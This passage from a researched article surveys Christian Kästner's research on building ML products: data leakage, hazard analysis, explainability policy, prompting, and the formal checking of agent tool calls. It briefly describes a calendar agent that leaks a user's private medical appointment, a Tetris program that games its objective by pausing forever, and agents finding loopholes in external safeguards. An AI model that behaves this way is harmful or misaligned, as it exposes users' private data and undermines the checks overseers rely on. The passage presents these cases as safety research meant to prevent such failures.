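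Training data caused the most frustration. One participant was supposed to build a model from a spreadsheet with 50 rows. Teams seldom wrote down what data they expected from one another, even when they hired an outside company to collect it. Few planned for what would happen after release, and only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any data on how their system performed in use.

Nahar and her co-authors recommended involving data scientists early in discussions of requirements, writing down what each team expects, and budgeting for engineering work around the model. Ten participants commented on a draft and broadly agreed with it. But the researchers interviewed few managers and no clients, and in several organisations they spoke to only one person. The study shows what kinds of conflict occur, but not how common they are in the industry.

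Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, again including Lewis, Zhou and Kästner, combined 50 earlier papers based on interviews or surveys in *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (2023). The papers covered more than 4,758 participants, from 947 interviews and 3,811 survey responses, not counting seven papers that gave no number. The researchers extracted 520 passages about difficulties and sorted them into groups.

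Nineteen of the 50 papers contained complaints that the researchers classified as difficulty testing models without specifications. Practitioners did not know how accurate a model had to be or which mistakes were acceptable, and they struggled to find realistic test data. Seventeen papers described unrealistic expectations among customers or colleagues, and 17 described trouble turning a business goal into a measurable target for a model.

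These figures count papers, not people, and some people may have taken part in more than one study. A paper may not mention a problem because its questions were about something else. The researchers also chose the headings, so the 19 papers are stronger evidence that testing is a common complaint than that missing specifications cause it.

The results give some support to the postulate in Kästner and Kang's 2020 paper on their course. Nahar and colleagues noted that engineers on conventional projects also complain about vague requirements and poor teamwork, and they thought machine learning made these problems worse. However, they had no conventional projects for comparison, and they considered some of the problems with data, models and testing to be new.

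### Misleading test scores

Developers normally measure a model's fit by testing it on data they set aside before training. If information from the test data slips into training, a problem called data leakage, the score can be too high. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool to detect such leakage. Chenyang Yang of Carnegie Mellon led the work, and Lewis and Kästner took part.

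They demonstrated the danger with random numbers. Their program generated 200 rows of data with 10,000 columns and randomly assigned each row to one of two classes. It picked the 25 columns that best matched the classes, and only then divided the rows into training and test data. There was nothing to learn, so the model should have scored about 50% on the test, but it scored 76% because the test rows had already influenced the choice of columns.

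Like Kästner's earlier checkers, the tool inspects code without running it. It follows each dataset through the program and separates operations that change each row independently, which are harmless, from those that combine many rows. Combining rows, for example to compute an average, can carry information from the test data into training. The tool also looks for training data that overlaps with test data, and for test data that developers have used repeatedly to choose between models.

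The researchers ran the tool on 107,603 notebooks from GitHub. Notebooks are documents that mix code with notes and results, and data scientists commonly use them for experiments. The tool reported at least one form of leakage in 29.6% of them. The share was 33.0% among homework notebooks and 16.2% among tutorials, whose readers may copy the mistake.

The true share could be higher. In a sample of 100 notebooks, the researchers found leakage in 40 by hand. The tool raised 41 warnings on this sample, 40 of them correct, but missed 19 other cases. Checking by hand was also hard, and the researchers had to correct their first judgement on seven notebooks.

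When Yang and colleagues experimented with some of the notebooks, the leaks often had only a marginal effect on accuracy. The tool also can't detect test data stored outside a notebook, so it may wrongly warn that a developer has no independent test. And public notebooks include a lot of coursework, so they are weak evidence about code inside companies. To guard against leaks in contract work, the researchers suggested that the customer keep the test data and evaluate the finished model.

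### Products with public code

Interviews depend on what people remember and choose to tell, and companies rarely let researchers read their code. For *The Product Beyond the Model* (2023), Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, again including Lewis, Zhou and Kästner, looked for complete products whose code was public. Most machine-learning code on GitHub consists of libraries, experiments and homework. Only one of the first 500 results for "machine learning" was a product for end users.

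The group started with 430,902 projects and automatically filtered them for a user interface and signs of machine learning, which left 11,257. They inspected about 4,000 of these by hand and ended up with 262 products, including a plant identifier, a video-conferencing program and software for making deepfakes. They then studied 30 of the products for 10 to 15 hours each.

| Practice | Products out of 30 |
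|---|---|
| Tests of ordinary software functions | 23 |
| Tests of the model | 8 |
| Checks on the data | 2 |
| Monitoring of the model in use | 1 |

As far as the researchers could tell, most of these products had no data scientist among their core contributors. Of the 92 core contributors whose background they could identify, 74 were software engineers. The researchers saw little of the separation between specialists that the interview participants had described. Small teams are one likely reason, since 13 of the 30 products had only one core contributor.

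The study also gave evidence against the idea that a model is a separate module. In 12 products, developers changed the machine-learning code and the rest of the code together more often than expected by chance. In one speech-recognition program, the machine-learning code directly updated a button on the screen, so changing the button also meant changing that code.

Weak testing may matter less in these products than the table suggests. The model was optional in 13 of them, and 23 only displayed its predictions and left any decision to the user. The researchers deliberately chose many large and popular products for the sample of 30, so its percentages do not describe open-source software in general. Public records also omit private conversations and any testing that developers did elsewhere. Nahar and colleagues thought the products resembled the work of start-ups more than that of big technology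 companies.

### The textbook

Kästner turned the course into a textbook, *Machine Learning in Production: From Models to Products*, which MIT Press published on 8 April 2025. He assumes that readers can already train a model or write a prompt, and asks what else they need to build a product, trust its quality and keep it running.

When Kästner and Kang prepared the first course, they found that most AI books dealt with modelling techniques. They discussed two exceptions. Smith's *Machine Learning Systems* concentrated on particular technical solutions. Hulten's *Building Intelligent Systems* came closest to what they wanted, and they assigned chapters from it.

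Kästner's book follows the order of a software project. After the introduction, the first chapters cover whether to use machine learning, what the product should achieve, and how to plan for the model's mistakes. Deployment and operations, the subject of MLOps, come later as part of the system's design. The chapters on quality start with the model, then cover the data, the automated steps that produce the model, the whole system, and experiments with real users.

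The book is also free to read online under a Creative Commons licence that allows non-commercial sharing but not altered versions, and Kästner donates his royalties to the charity Evidence Action. The slides and assignments of the Carnegie Mellon course are public too.

Such material is still uncommon in degree programmes. In *Teaching Machine Learning to Software Engineers*, Kahani and Jaskolka (2026) compared the required courses of five undergraduate programmes and surveyed software engineering instructors. The instructors strongly supported teaching students to monitor models and track their versions, but few of the programmes covered either.

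## Safety, language models and his present role

Kästner, who advises treating models as unreliable components, explained how to build a safe product from them in a 2021 essay, *Why Robustness is not Enough for Safety and Security in Machine Learning*, and more briefly in *Safety*, a chapter of his textbook. In projects across industry, government and universities, he had seen people discuss safety almost entirely in terms of model robustness. He argued that robustness only makes a model more reliable, and that safety depends on what the whole system does when the model is wrong.

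### Robust models can still cause harm

A model is robust for a given input if small changes to that input leave its prediction the same. Write f for the model, x for the input, d for a measure of the distance between two inputs, and ε for the size of change that matters. The model is robust at x if this holds for every other input x′:

d(x, x′) < ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x′)

A detector of traffic signs should still recognise a stop sign when the photo is slightly blurred or tilted. Researchers have made one such detector mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign by putting a few small stickers on the stop sign. Developers have to decide which changes to an input count as small, based on the disturbances they expect, such as rain on the camera. A product can check each prediction for robustness while it runs, and hand over to a person or a backup system if the check fails. But one check often takes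 as much computation as several thousand ordinary predictions, and every useful model has some inputs for which a tiny change alters the prediction.

The formula compares a model's predictions with one another, not with the truth, so a model can be robust and wrong. In an invented example, adapted from a delivery robot in the textbook, the robot's camera model fails to recognise a person carrying a large box and gives the same answer for every slightly darker or blurrier version of the picture. The prediction is robust, but the robot still drives into the person. A distance sensor that stops the motor whenever anything comes too close would prevent the collision without having to recognise a person.

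Such a safeguard can achieve more than a better model. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the robots pass a million people a year and the model misses one in 10,000, which makes 100 dangerous mistakes. A model ten times as good would still make ten. If the developers keep the old model and add a sensor that fails once in 1,000 times, they can expect one collision in ten years, assuming the model and the sensor fail independently. The benefit is smaller if heavy rain blinds both the camera and the sensor.

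Kästner borrowed an illustration from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve prevents the explosion even in a tank with thinner walls.

Engineers of aircraft and medical devices have long used methods such as hazard analysis, redundancy and real-time monitoring, which the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists among their basic tools. Kästner wants developers of everyday products to use these methods too. The harms he considers include stress, pollution and political polarisation as well as injuries.

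### Hazard analysis for everyday products

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a whole system could cause harm, and for measures to prevent that harm. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, argued that developers should do it for any product with a machine-learned model, even one that looks harmless. They pointed out that a harm a company calls an "unintended consequence" may have been foreseeable, even though nobody anticipated it.

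They adapted System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from aviation and other high-risk fields that works backwards from harm:

1. List the people the system affects, what they value, and the losses they could suffer. Find the hazards, or conditions that could lead to each loss, and turn each hazard into a requirement.
2. Decide which controllers will enforce the requirements. A controller can be a piece of software, a human supervisor or a working procedure.
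3. Ask what would happen if a controller's action were missing, wrong, badly timed, out of order, too long or too short.
4. Work out why that might happen, and improve the controllers.

As an example, Hong and colleagues analysed an assistant that recommends hiking trails inside ChatGPT. They used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to suggest entries at each step, and made the final choices themselves. They listed 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, and merged the hazards into 50. Finding the hazards took the model a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The researchers said they would otherwise have missed the hazard that the assistant might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions.

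They designed controllers for three of the 50 hazards: poor personalisation, a lack of monitoring, and no way for users to withdraw consent. When they checked the design, they found that nothing ensured anyone would look at the dashboard they had planned for showing the system's performance. They added automatic alerts, a process for reducing false alarms, and monthly meetings with the person responsible.

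This shows that the method can produce ideas with little effort, but the count of 1,159 hazards measures only quantity, and the researchers did not pursue the dangerous trails. They also did the analysis themselves, so the paper does not show that ordinary developers could do it well or that it would prevent harm. Hong and colleagues called their work a position paper and acknowledged that developers might rely too heavily on the language model or treat the analysis as paperwork. Interview studies by others had found practitioners reluctant to fit hazard analysis into fast-moving projects.

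The language model is also a new source of error. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), by other researchers, applies STPA to AI-assisted safety tools. The hazards it identifies include a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report emailed before anyone has resolved its errors.

### Agents that use tools

A language-model agent plans its own steps and calls tools, such as an email program or a database. The result of each call goes back into the model, which chooses the next step. This makes the agent flexible, but its developers cannot list in advance everything it might do.

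*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong et al., 2026), which Kästner and Kang co-wrote, uses the example of a calendar agent with three tools, for listing events, changing events and sending emails. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. With the user's approval, the agent moves the meeting, then reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. The researchers treat this as a feature interaction because the harm comes from the combination of tools, without a malfunction in any of them or an attacker.

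A common defence is to have another language model check each email. Doshi and colleagues objected that this model might not identify an appointment as sensitive, and that an attacker can keep trying until an email gets through. Asking the user to approve every step doesn't work well either, because people stop reading frequent warnings.

The researchers instead used a version of STPA to derive two requirements, that emails must not reveal private information and that attendees must hear about changes promptly. They then turned these into precise rules about tool calls. Each email must leave out data that is private to people other than the recipient, including anything derived from such data. Each change to an event must be followed directly by one email to every attendee. Separate software would check every call before it ran, using four kinds of rule:

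| Rule | Calendar example |
|---|---|
| Block | Private data may not go into an email |
| Require | Each attendee must get an email after a change |
| Allow without asking | The first such email to each attendee |
| Ask the user | Whether to include private information |

To apply these rules, the software needs information about which data is private and what each tool can do. Doshi and colleagues proposed adding mandatory labels to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The labels would list a tool's capabilities and indicate whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy.

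The researchers tested the idea only on a formal model of such a system, written in the logical language Alloy. Alloy's analyser searches all sequences of steps up to a fixed length for one that breaks a rule. It quickly found leaks of private data without the rules and none with them. The agent could still create an event, move it and notify the participants with the rules in place. The researchers had not yet built the software that would intercept real tool calls, or measured how many warnings users would see.

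The guarantee therefore covers the formal model, and it would apply to a real agent only if the labels were correct and the agent could not bypass the checks. Kästner similarly writes in his textbook that formal proofs in general do not rule out accidents, because developers may have made wrong assumptions or missed a requirement.

Doshi and colleagues deliberately limited their proposal to agents with a narrow task. They considered general-purpose agents hard to secure because nobody can state precise safety requirements for so many uses. Roboticists have met the same difficulty. In the GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the researcher Robey recalls that engineers could anticipate most risks, so robots could often just shut down at predefined limits. His co-author Hamed Hassani agrees with Kästner that safety must cover the whole system.

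Kästner's claim that a better model is not enough applies at least as strongly to general-purpose systems, because more uses mean more ways to go wrong, but his remedy is harder to apply to them. A distance sensor can stop a robot without interpreting the situation, whereas filtering out harmful advice requires interpreting the text, which usually means relying on another fallible model. Developers can still restrict concrete actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Companies that build a narrow product on a general model can analyse that product, but the general model's maker has no complete list of uses to analyse. Doshi and colleagues accepted that in high-stakes settings developers might have to give agents very little autonomy or not use them.

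### Explanations and the people who need them

Many safeguards depend on a person, such as a doctor who reviews a model's diagnosis, and that person may need an explanation of the model's answer. European data protection law is often read as giving people a right to an explanation, but it is vague about what a good one is. Kästner and colleagues studied whether a clearer policy could help.

*Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2024), which Nahar, Rowlett, Bray and others, including Kästner, presented at the fairness conference FAccT, describes a ten-week experiment in writing an enforceable policy. Researchers with policy backgrounds drafted rules, while others with AI backgrounds tried to comply with them or find loopholes. Each week the whole group discussed how well the draft had worked.

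The researchers found that repeated feedback improved the drafts, and that policy writers need to discuss what evidence would prove compliance. Studies with human subjects were an important form of evidence, since a developer can easily claim that an explanation is clear. They were optimistic because students with little policy experience had produced something usable fairly quickly. But one small team both wrote and tested the policy, and a company with money at stake might look harder for loopholes.

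The 2025 follow-up, *The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations*, was less encouraging. The researchers asked 124 students to explain a device that uses smartphone pictures to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. They randomly assigned each student one of six policies. Each policy was either a short paragraph or a longer text with eight specific requirements, and its stated purpose was either to protect people's dignity or to help people and AI work together, or it had no stated purpose. Each student wrote one explanation of the model as a whole and two of individual results, then assessed their own compliance with the policy.

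*Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) reports that participants struggled to write explanations that would mean much to end users, and that the choice of policy made little difference. The participants were students working on a single device, so professionals with access to doctors and patients might do better. Still, the result weakens the hope from the first experiment, because developers do not learn how to explain a model to a patient from a well-written policy.

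### Language models in products

The problem of missing specifications takes a new form when developers add a language model to a product. They usually control the model with instructions in ordinary language, called a prompt, and the same prompt can produce different answers.

In *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) studied how product teams at Microsoft were coping with language models. Working with researchers from the company, they conducted 26 interviews and collected 332 survey responses. One engineer called the language model "a big unknown that makes me very uncomfortable". The study identified 19 practices that teams were exploring to test their products and keep them working. All the participants came from one large company, and the list is not evidence that each practice works.

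Part of the difficulty is that prompts leave out requirements. A developer might ask for summaries of customer complaints and forget to say that they must not contain names. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi, Kästner and colleagues (2025) found that models met 41.1% of unstated requirements by themselves, but that this behaviour was fragile. When developers changed the model or the prompt, underspecified prompts were twice as likely to give worse results, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%.

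Writing every requirement into the prompt did not consistently help, because the models had trouble following many instructions at once and some requirements conflicted. Standard tools for improving prompts also brought little benefit. Yang and colleagues developed methods that take the requirements into account, which performed a modest 4.8% better on average than the alternatives. Newer models may follow long instructions better. The researchers also recommended that developers look for missing requirements, test for them and keep monitoring the product after release.

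### Alignment and existential risk

In the textbook chapter on safety, Kästner treats the alignment of advanced AI as a problem of requirements. The alignment problem is the difficulty of giving an AI system an objective that matches what people want. A delivery robot whose only objective is to arrive quickly may endanger cyclists, because nobody included their safety in the objective. AI systems are also good at finding loopholes. One program that played Tetris learned to pause the game forever to avoid losing.

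In *Safety*, Kästner wrote that misalignment is not usually a serious safety concern for the products his book covers, and that traditional safety engineering is the best way to deal with most practical risks. He still advised developers to consider badly chosen objectives in their hazard analysis. He expected misalignment to become a bigger problem as systems gain autonomy. He thought alignment might become much more important, and could even involve existential risks, if artificial general intelligence ever arrived. The chapter gives no probability or date for an existential catastrophe.

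The online text dates from June 2024, and its distinction between ordinary products and a future general intelligence is harder to apply to agents that already plan their own steps. An external safeguard such as a distance sensor protects against a model's mistakes, but a system that searches for ways to reach its goal might find a loophole in the safeguard too. The 2026 proposal partly addresses this by placing the checks outside the agent's control, although it deals with everyday harm such as leaked data, not catastrophe.

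### Present role

In late 2026 Kästner is on the faculty of the Software and Societal Systems department, formerly the Institute for Software Research, in Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science. Sources differ on his rank. His homepage described him as an associate professor in 2025. Paderborn University's *Distinguished Lecture by Professor Christian Kästner* (2024) calls him a professor in the text and an associate professor in the photo caption. American universities use "professor" both for the highest rank and as a general title, so the notice is weak evidence of a promotion. The notice also lists him as director of the doctoral programme in software engineering.

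The Paderborn lecture, in January 2025, had the same title, "From Models to Systems: On the Role of Software Engineering for Machine Learning", as his keynote at CAIN 2024, a conference on engineering AI systems. In it he called for more teaching and research on whole products. He and Uwe Zdun of the University of Vienna are the two programme chairs for CAIN 2027, according to its *Organizing Committee* page. Programme chairs oversee the selection of papers. He and Gordon Fraser had the same job at the 2018 conference on Automated Software Engineering (ASE), according to its *Call for Participation*.

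He co-chaired the area on human and social aspects at the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering, according to his conference profile, *Christian Kästner*. He also co-chaired the conference's shadow programme committee, which gives less experienced researchers practice in reviewing papers, and has the same role for 2027.

He has also continued to work on programs with many settings. According to the University of South Carolina's *Research intends to develop a shift in testing and debugging*, the US National Science Foundation awarded Pooyan Jamshidi, a former postdoctoral researcher of Kästner's, $1.2 million over four years to find the causes of poor performance in highly configurable machine-learning systems. Jamshidi worked on the project with Kästner and Baishakhi Ray of Columbia University.
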